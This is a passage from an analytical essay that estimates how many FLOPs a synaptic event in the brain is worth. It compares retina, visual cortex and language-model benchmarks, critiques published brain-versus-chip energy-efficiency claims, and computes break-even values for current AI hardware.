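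These operations use whole numbers of 2 to 4 bits, so calling them FLOPs overstates their complexity. Researchers also disagree somewhat about how many bits the conventional network in the comparison should use. *Is Conventional SNN Really Efficient?* (2023) treats a network that runs for *T* steps as comparable to one with *T*-bit numbers. Over 8 steps, a unit can send from 0 to 8 spikes, and these 9 possible totals fit in 4 bits. The spikes can also form 256 patterns, which take 8 bits. The choice between 4 and 8 bits depends on whether the receiving unit responds only to the total or also to the timing.

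Some published ratios are higher because they compare a spiking network with a conventional version of the same network, not with a separately trained one. *Neuromorphic Decoding and Dynamical Image Reconstruction* (2026) describes a spiking network that rebuilds images from the signals of retinal cells, using 5.0e9 synaptic operations per sample. Running the same network with ordinary arithmetic would take 6.8e10 MACs, which implies 27 FLOPs per event at two FLOPs per MAC. The paper did not compare image quality with that of a separately trained conventional network. A conventional network designed for the task might be much smaller, in which case each event would replace fewer FLOPs.

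A count of synaptic operations also leaves out the work of updating each unit. *Energy efficiency analysis of Spiking Neural Networks for space applications* (2025) counts these updates separately and converts everything into equivalent MACs. The updates add little work in most artificial networks, because many events arrive for each one. For example, a unit with 1,000 inputs that each spike in a tenth of the steps receives 100 events per update. A brain simulation with 1-millisecond steps has only one event per update at the standard count. The artificial networks are also simpler, since their spikes cause instant jumps of fixed size and their units have no dendrites. Their 0.3 to 2 FLOPs per event is therefore a good estimate for these simple events but only weak evidence about biological ones.

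### Scaling up from the retina

The retina is one of the easiest living circuits to compare with a machine, because researchers know fairly well what it does. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec 1998) gives the best-known version of the estimate that scales 1e9 instructions per second for the retina up to 1e14 for the brain. Moravec, a roboticist, reasoned that each of the million fibres in the optic nerve signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and that robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection.

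His total for the brain depends on scaling by volume. In an earlier version, described in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he scaled by the number of neurons and got 1e13. Carlsmith also tried scaling by mass, synapses and energy use, and found that the same 1e9 could give totals from 1e12 to 1e15.

Sarpeshkar lists about 1e9 synapses in the retina and assumes that each does 12 computations a second, which makes 1.2e10 events a second. If we treat an instruction as a FLOP, Moravec's estimate for the retina comes to 0.08 FLOPs per event. His estimate for the whole brain comes to one FLOP per event at the standard count. The two figures differ because scaling by volume gives the rest of the brain as much computation per synapse as the retina, while the standard count gives each synapse one event a second instead of twelve.

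Even the number of events is doubtful. Some neurons in early sensory systems release neurotransmitter continuously, in amounts that depend on their voltage. Their synapses have no arriving spikes to count, so Sarpeshkar's figure of 12 a second is an assumption about how often a computer would need to recalculate their output.

The task is also incomplete, because the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It anticipates where a moving object is going, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adapts to huge changes in brightness, and helps to suppress vision while the eyes jump. Moravec had in mind efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, rather than reproduce individual cells. His figures allow 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron in the brain, which he thought was probably too few to simulate one.

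Researchers have since trained deep networks to predict the spikes of ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons, and these networks use far more computation. Carlsmith examined two of them. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) used a three-layer convolutional network to predict how salamander cells respond to natural scenes. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the recordings, compared with 0.8 for the retina's own reliability. Batty and colleagues (2017) used a network with memory on primate cells, and it captured about 80% of the explainable variance.

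| Method | FLOP/s for the whole retina | FLOPs per event at 1.2e10 events/s | FLOP/s scaled to the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting edges and movement | 1e9 | 0.08 | 1e12 to 1e15 |
| Convolutional network predicting spikes | 1e13 | 800 | 1e16 to 1e19 |
| Network with memory predicting spikes | 1e14 | 8,000 | 1e17 to 1e20 |

The networks' totals depend heavily on how many cells can share one network. The convolutional network takes about 2e10 FLOP/s to predict a single cell, but most of that work is in its early layers, which all the cells can use, so predicting 2,500 cells would take only 2.24e10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith multiplied the resulting figure of about 1e7 FLOP/s per cell by a million ganglion cells. A typical experiment recorded only 5 to 15 cells, and if no more than that could share a network, the total for the retina would be about 200 times higher. For the network with memory,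 he assumed no sharing.

It is also doubtful that the retina's job needs this much arithmetic. The salamander network takes in black-and-white images of 50 by 50 pixels. EfficientNet-B2, which names the objects in photographs, takes in colour images of about 224 by 224 pixels. Running it on ten images a second takes 1e10 FLOP/s, half as much as the salamander network, even though it must also find edges before it can recognise objects. Predicting the exact output of a few cells seems to take more arithmetic than doing useful work with a picture, as was also the case for the deep network that imitated a single cortical neuron. Carlsmith treats the high retina figures as only weak evidence that the brain needs more than 1e17 FLOP/s.

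### Visual cortex and the wheelbarrow problem

EfficientNet-B2 can substitute for part of the visual cortex. It uses about 1e9 FLOPs to sort an image into one of 1,000 categories, and the right category is among its top five guesses about 95% of the time. A person who took the same test scored 94.9%. People can recognise about ten images a second, so 1e10 FLOP/s seems enough to match them on this task.

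The primary visual cortex (V1) has between 3e8 and 3e9 neurons. At 1,000 events per neuron per second, it handles 3e11 to 3e12 events a second. If object recognition used all of V1 and no other part of the brain, the estimate would be between 0.003 and 0.03 FLOPs per event.

That is surely too low, since V1 does many other things. In mice, its activity changes with the animal's movement and with where the animal thinks it is in a maze. Cadena and colleagues (2019) recorded 307 V1 neurons in monkeys and kept 166, dropping those for which the picture on the screen explained less than 15% of the variation in firing. For the neurons they kept, a model built on an image-recognition network accounted for about half of the variation that the picture could explain. The network and the cortex apparently do some of the same work, but nobody knows how much.

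Carlsmith therefore guessed at the share of the tissue involved and at how much bigger the network would have to be to see as well as a person. A factor of 10 would allow for the retina's finer resolution. A factor of 100 is about the difference between EfficientNet-B2 and a larger network that performs better on photographs unlike those it was trained on. He took the factor of 1,000 "out of thin air".

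| Tissue assumed to do the task | Increase in the network's FLOPs | FLOP/s | Events per second | FLOPs per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of visual cortex | 10 times | 1e11 | 1e11 to 1e12 | 0.1 to 1 |
| 1% of visual cortex | 100 times | 1e12 | 1e10 to 1e11 | 10 to 100 |
| 1% of V1 | 1,000 times | 1e13 | 3e9 to 3e10 | 300 to 3,000 |

Both guesses shift the result in the same direction, so the range spans more than four orders of magnitude. The choice of task can also change the result. EfficientDet-D7, which finds and outlines several objects in a picture instead of naming one, uses about 300 times as many FLOPs per image as EfficientNet-B2.

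Human vision is also hard to reduce to a test score. People can tell apart thousands of faces and perhaps 30,000 kinds of object, pick out their own mug from a shelf of similar ones, and see a room as a space they can walk through. But these networks can identify more breeds of dog than most people can. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The question may have no answer, in which case even a lower bound of one millionth would be unjustified.

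Other tasks give lower values, with the same weakness. Carlsmith cites Eric Drexler's 2019 estimates for two language systems. One recognised speech in real time with 1e9 FLOP/s. Drexler judged that people use more than 0.1% of the brain for this, which gives less than 0.01 FLOPs per event at the standard count. The other translated a sentence a second with 1e11 FLOP/s. If translation takes 1% of the brain, this gives 0.1 FLOPs per event. Kurzweil's estimate for working out where a sound comes from, 1e11 calculations a second for 0.1% of the brain, gives one calculation per event.

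### What running a language model implies

Current AI models do whole jobs that people do, so comparing them with the brain takes less guessing about what share of the brain a task uses. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it uses every active weight in one multiplication and one addition. Many models leave most of their weights idle for any given token. The leading companies don't publish the sizes of their 2026 models, so we can try round figures of 100 billion and a trillion active weights.

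Olin-Ammentorp puts speech at 200 words a minute and a word at two tokens, which makes 6.7 tokens a second. The smaller model would need

6.7 tokens × 1e11 weights × 2 FLOPs ≈ 1.3e12 FLOP/s

That is about 0.013 FLOPs per event at the brain's 1e14 events a second, or 0.13 for the larger model. These figures leave out the computation for looking back over earlier text, which becomes important in long documents.

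Like energy per word, this measure attributes the whole brain's activity to speech, which lowers the estimated FLOPs per event. Olin-Ammentorp defends this by arguing that the brain's other activities are not "optional", since a person can't switch off sight or balance in order to talk. That is reasonable for estimating what it takes to replace the speaker, but less reasonable for estimating how many FLOPs each event in the synapses that produce speech is equivalent to. If only a tenth of the events contributed, the FLOPs per event would be ten times higher.

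Speaking may also be too easy a test, because many models now write out long passages of working before they answer. Suppose a model with 100 billion active weights processes 10 million tokens to do a programming job that takes a person eight hours. The model uses 2e18 FLOPs and the person's brain handles 2.9e18 events, which gives 0.7 FLOPs per event. The figure would be 0.07 with a million tokens, and 7 with the trillion-weight model and 10 million tokens. The result therefore depends on how many tokens the model needs for the job, as well as on its size.

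These figures don't include training. A brain learns with the same synapses it uses for everything else, so its event count already includes learning. A model's training takes separate computation, which can be enormous. Carlsmith cites an older image network that used 1e10 FLOPs to classify a picture and about 1e19 to train, a billion times more. For a language model, suppose training takes 1e26 FLOPs. A brain handles about 1e23 events in its first 30 years, so if we assigned all the training to one replacement worker, it would add about 1,000 FLOPs per event.

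But developers don't train a model to replace only one worker. Moravec pointed out in 1998 that every copy of a program starts out fully educated, whereas each animal has to learn for itself. If a million copies of the model each did 30 years of work, training would add only 0.001 FLOPs per event. The number of FLOPs needed to replace an event therefore depends partly on how many copies people run, which has nothing to do with synapses.

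### Why a successful substitute does not settle the exchange rate

A program that does a job with 0.01 FLOPs per event shows only that 0.01 is enough for that job. A later program may need fewer, even though the synapses do the same thing.

Computers have worked out the best move in every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, except those where castling is still possible, and stored the results in tables. A program with these tables plays such endings perfectly by looking up each move, which takes almost no arithmetic. A grandmaster who thinks about one of these positions for ten seconds uses 1e15 synaptic events and may still choose the wrong move. The ratio of the program's FLOPs to the grandmaster's synaptic events is practically zero, but this extreme result arises only because the program looks up moves instead of calculating them. Building the tables took a great deal of computation,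 and no such table could cover a whole game of chess or everything else the grandmaster's brain does.

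## How FLOPs per event changes efficiency comparisons

People often say that the brain computes far more efficiently than any chip because it runs on only 20 watts. Checking that claim means working out how much computation the brain gets from each joule of energy:

brain's FLOPs per joule = events per second × FLOPs per event ÷ watts

At the standard count of 1e14 events per second, a brain using 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, performs 5e12 events per joule. The table compares the brain with an illustrative chip that does 1e13 FLOPs per joule.

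| FLOPs per event | Source of the value | Brain's FLOPs per joule | Brain's efficiency relative to the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Language model producing words at speaking speed | 5e10 | 0.005 |
| 1 | One addition per event | 5e12 | 0.5 |
| 50 | Sarpeshkar's budget, including learning | 2.5e14 | 25 |
| 1,200 | Hodgkin–Huxley model of each neuron | 6e15 | 600 |
| 2e7 | Deep network imitating one cortical cell | 1e20 | 1e7 |

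Every row compares the same brain with the same chip, but the brain ranges from 200 times less efficient than the chip to 10 million times more efficient, depending on how many FLOPs an event is assumed to be worth. The two are equally efficient at 2 FLOPs per event, which is the chip's FLOPs per joule divided by the brain's events per joule. If an event is worth more than that, the brain is more efficient.

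### What current chips do with a joule

Nvidia's R200 entered volume production in 2026. According to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, the chip has a peak rate of about 5e16 FLOP/s in a 4-bit format and draws 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, so it does about 2.5e13 FLOPs per joule. At that efficiency, the break-even value is 5 FLOPs per event.

The table gives break-even values for other chips and formats. Its last three columns cover Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e15 events per second. "Sparse" ratings apply when the chip can skip some multiplications by zero, and they include the skipped ones.

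| Hardware and format | Type of rate | FLOPs per joule | Break-even at 1e13 events/s | At 1e14 | At 1e15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R200, 4-bit, running models | Peak, sparse | 2.5e13 | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |
| R200, 4-bit, training | Peak, sparse | 1.8e13 | 36 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| B200, 16-bit | Peak, sparse | 4e12 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| AI hardware in 2026, 16-bit or shorter | Sustained, estimated | 1e12 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
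| El Capitan supercomputer, 64-bit | Measured | 5.9e10 | 0.12 | 0.012 | 0.0012 |

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* also lists 4e13 FLOPs per joule for the B200 in a 4-bit format, which would make this 2024 chip more efficient than its successor. That figure seems to be double what it should be. Nvidia announced the B200 with a 4-bit rate of 2e16 FLOP/s, which at 1 kilowatt is 2e13 FLOPs per joule.

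The break-even value has risen greatly in a decade. A V100 from 2017 does 1e14 FLOP/s on about 300 watts, so its break-even value is 0.07. At one FLOP per event, the brain is 15 times as efficient as a V100 but a fifth as efficient as an R200 at its peak. The V100's rate is for 16-bit multiplications, and part of the gain since then comes from shorter number formats.

### How many events the brain can afford

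A tenfold error in the event count changes the break-even value tenfold, as the table shows. With 1,000 synapses per neuron, Lennie's firing rate of 0.16 Hz gives 1.6e13 events per second and a break-even value of 31 for the R200. Lennie's own synapse count is higher and gives about 5e13 events per second for the cortex alone, which lowers the break-even value to 10.

The brain's energy supply also puts an upper limit on the event count. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) estimates that one synaptic transmission uses about 100,000 ATP molecules, or 1e-14 joules. If all 20 watts went to synaptic transmission, the brain could support 2e15 events per second, and the R200's break-even value would be 0.25 FLOPs per event. If only one event in four causes a release, and the estimate applies only to those events, the limit rises to 8e15 events per second. At the standard count, transmission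 would use at most 1 of the brain's 20 watts.

### Waiting for memory

Chips spend much of their energy on moving data. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites estimates that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, twice the estimate for a synaptic transmission. Fetching the two numbers from memory takes about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much as adding them. A chip that fetched new numbers for every addition would do fewer than 1e9 additions per joule. Counting one FLOP per event, the brain would be about 6,500 times as efficient as that chip.

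AI companies avoid most of this by batching, which means answering many users' requests together so that the chip can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token with a simple formula, where *b* is the number of requests in the batch, *k* is the energy for loading the weights and *m* is the energy for processing each token:

energy per token = (*m* × *b* + *k*) / *b*

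For example, if *k* is 50 joules and *m* is 1 joule, a token takes 51 joules when generated for a single user and 2 joules in a batch of 50.

We estimate that an R200 without batching would run at less than 0.2% of its peak rate, because memory bandwidth would limit it. The chip reads about 22 terabytes a second from its main memory, and a 4-bit weight takes up half a byte, so it can fetch 4.4e13 weights a second. For a single user, it does one multiply-accumulate (two FLOPs) with each weight, or 8.8e13 FLOP/s. If it still drew 2 kilowatts, it would do 4.4e10 FLOPs per joule, and the break-even value would fall from 5 to about 0.009. The real drop would be smaller, because the chip draws less power while waiting for memory. To reach its peak rate, it would have to use each weight it fetches for nearly 600 tokens.

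The brain doesn't batch, since it serves one person. Peak rates are therefore reasonable for comparing a brain with one user's share of a busy data centre, but they overstate the performance of a chip that has to run a single mind by itself. Carlsmith sets this problem aside by assuming that a computer has enough memory and communication to keep its arithmetic units busy. He warns that we therefore can't tell from his FLOP/s figures which actual computers could match the brain.

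### Taking published comparisons apart

Olin-Ammentorp's range of 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per second per watt counts one operation per synaptic event. He uses a firing rate of 0.7 Hz, and the tenfold spread comes entirely from his estimate of 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. He found that chips using 4-bit and 8-bit integers approached or exceeded the lower figure, and projected that within the next decade a digital multiplication might take no more energy than a synaptic event. The R200's peak of 25 trillion is already well inside his range. But if a synaptic event is equivalent to a full multiply-accumulate, which chip makers count as two operations, the brain's range doubles to 7 to 70 trillion.

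*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* reaches a very different result because it uses 1e16 FLOP/s for the brain, which implies 100 FLOPs per event. Its full range of 1e15 to 1e17 FLOP/s implies 10 to 1,000. The paper concludes that the brain is about 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude more efficient than AI hardware in sustained use, and its central figures give a ratio of 500. At one FLOP per event, that ratio would fall to 5, or to 0.2 against the R200's peak rate.

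The paper cites the 2021 journal version of Levy and Calvert (2020), *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, for its brain figure. The paper says that 1e16 is in line with reviews that count synaptic events as FLOPs and adjust for the roughly 95% of neural energy that goes to communication. Levy and Calvert support that split. They first estimated that computation in the cortex uses 0.2 watts and that long-distance communication uses over 20 times as much. In the journal version, they changed these figures to 0.1 watts and 35 times.

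But we can't work out how many FLOPs an event is worth from how the brain divides its energy. Discounting the standard count of 1e14 FLOP/s by 95% would lower it to 5e12, not raise it to 1e16. We could instead divide the standard count by only the 0.2 watts used for computation. At one FLOP per event, this gives 5e14 FLOPs per joule, the same as 1e16 FLOP/s on 20 watts. A fair comparison would then have to leave out the chip's communication energy too. At 20 femtojoules per addition, a chip does 5e13 additions per joule, so the brain would be about 10 times as efficient as the chip, rather than 500 times.

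Levy and Calvert measure the brain's output in bits, and estimate a little over 7 bits per second for each neuron. At 1,000 events per second, that is about 0.007 bits per event. Their study is good evidence that communication dominates the cortex's energy use, but not for a value of 100 FLOPs per event.

Jinxuan Ma and Wanlin Guo give a much higher estimate in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*. They multiply 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOPs per spike and by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second, which gives 86 petaFLOP/s to 1.72 exaFLOP/s (8.6e16 to 1.72e18 FLOP/s). Like Olin-Ammentorp, they count about one FLOP per event. Their estimate is higher because they use the maximum firing rate allowed by a neuron's refractory period, the short time after a spike when the neuron can't fire again.

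No brain could sustain that many transmissions, because at 1e-14 joules each they would take between 860 and 17,200 watts. Ma and Guo nevertheless divide by the 20 watts a brain uses at normal firing rates. With an average rate of 1 Hz, their method gives 8.6e13 to 8.6e14 FLOP/s, close to the usual estimates.

Their highest figure, 6.24e18 FLOP/s, comes from an estimate that the brain can store 7.48e18 bytes. They assume that it works through all of this every 50 milliseconds and that each FLOP involves three 64-bit numbers:

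7.48e18 × 8 / (3 × 64 × 0.05) ≈ 6.2e18 FLOP/s

The storage estimate assumes that a neuron can tell apart moments separated by the Planck time, about 5e-44 seconds. A spike lasts about 2e40 times longer. Ma and Guo call the Planck time a physical limit and acknowledge that the biological limit is unknown, so there is little reason to believe the estimate.

Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Achieves 79% Energy Efficiency* reports that Ma and Guo's work has since appeared in *National Science Review*, and repeats its claim that a brain equals about 78,000 graphics chips. The 79% compares the brain with the Landauer limit, the least energy physics allows for erasing one bit, about 3e-21 joules at body temperature. Ma and Guo count 128 bits per FLOP, so 6.24e18 FLOP/s would need at least 2.37 watts, which is 79% of the 3 watts they allow for the brain's computing and communication. At 1e14 FLOP/s,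 the same calculation gives 0.0013%. Levy and Calvert, who count bits instead of FLOPs, estimate that a neuron is about 1e8 times less efficient than the best possible.

Popular articles often give the ratio without a method. IFLScience quotes Advait Madhavan, a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, who wrote in 2023 that the brain does "the equivalent of an exaflop" on 20 watts. That would be 10,000 FLOPs per event at the standard count. Zimmer (2006), in *You're a Dim Bulb*, reports that the engineer Kwabena Boahen estimated 1e16 synaptic events per second on 10 watts. That is 1e-15 joules per event, a tenth of the estimate in *Energetics of the brain and AI*. Boahen said that a computer as powerful as the brain would need a gigawatt. At its peak 4-bit rate, an R200 would need about 400 watts for 1e16 FLOP/s, which is one FLOP per event at Boahen's count.

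The table divides each published total by the standard 1e14 events per second. The last column uses each source's own figure for the brain's power consumption.

| Source | Brain's operations per second | Implied FLOPs per event | Brain's efficiency relative to an R200 at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olin-Ammentorp | 7e13 to 7e14 | 0.7 to 7 | 0.14 to 1.4 |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 1e16 | 100 | 20 |
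| Boahen | 1e16 | 100 | 40 |
| Madhavan | 1e18 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Ma and Guo, from spikes | 8.6e16 to 1.72e18 | 860 to 17,200 | 170 to 3,400 |
| Ma and Guo, from storage | 6.24e18 | 62,400 | 12,500 |

### Errors that bias the ratio

**Mixing number formats.** Ma and Guo's list of chips includes Nvidia's RTX 4090, which does 82.5 trillion FLOP/s on 450 watts, or 1.8e11 FLOPs per joule. They label this rate 64-bit, but it is the chip's 32-bit rating. If an event is worth one 32-bit FLOP, the brain is 27 times as efficient as that chip. If the same event is compared with the R200's 4-bit rating, the brain appears only a fifth as efficient as the chip. The 4-bit comparison is fair only if 4-bit arithmetic is precise enough to replace the event.

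If a synaptic transmission does the same work as a chip's multiply-accumulate, both should count as the same number of operations, whether one or two. Counting one for the brain and two for the chip makes the brain look half as efficient as it is.

An estimate can easily discount failed releases twice when its event count and its FLOPs per event come from different papers. Suppose one spike in four causes a release and failures should count for nothing. Counting 2.5e13 releases per second at one FLOP each gives 2.5e13 FLOP/s, and so does counting 1e14 spike arrivals per second at a quarter of a FLOP each. Counting only the releases and also assigning each a quarter of a FLOP gives 6.25e12 FLOP/s, which is four times too low.

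At 1,200 FLOPs per event, the brain gets 6e15 FLOPs per joule, 240 times the R200's peak. But this compares the computation needed to simulate the brain's ion channels with the arithmetic the chip delivers to its users. If we rated a V100 the same way as the brain, by the 3e19 FLOP/s needed to simulate its transistors, it would get 1e17 FLOPs per joule and be about 17 times as efficient as the brain.

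The standard count is an average, while a chip's rating is a maximum that even a supercomputer running a test designed to keep it busy doesn't reach. Ma and Guo list El Capitan at its theoretical peak of 2.75e18 FLOP/s, but the measured efficiency in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* implies about 1.75e18.

The break-even value depends on whether we include the power used by supporting systems. A data centre typically uses 1.2 to 1.5 times as much electricity as its computers do, because of cooling and losses in power conversion. A brain needs a body, which uses about 100 watts in total. If we count the whole body's power for the brain and multiply the R200's power by 1.3 to include its share of the data centre's overhead, the break-even value rises from 5 to about 19 FLOPs per event.

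### Comparing energy per task

For a task that people and machines both do, we can avoid most of these problems by comparing the energy each uses. The brain's energy use doesn't depend on how many FLOPs we assign to an event.

In the eight-hour programming job discussed earlier, the person's brain uses 20 watts for 28,800 seconds, or about 580,000 joules. At a sustained 1e12 FLOPs per joule, the language model that needed 10 million tokens and 2e18 FLOPs would use 2 million joules, about 3.5 times as much as the brain. If it needed only a million tokens, it would use about a third as much.

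The chip's efficiency in practice matters just as much. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the efficiency of current AI chips in large-scale use at 1e12 to 1e13 FLOPs per joule, so the 10-million-token job could take 200,000 to 2 million joules. Metering the electricity used could narrow that range, but no measurement of a chip or a brain will determine which value from the first table belongs in the efficiency formula.
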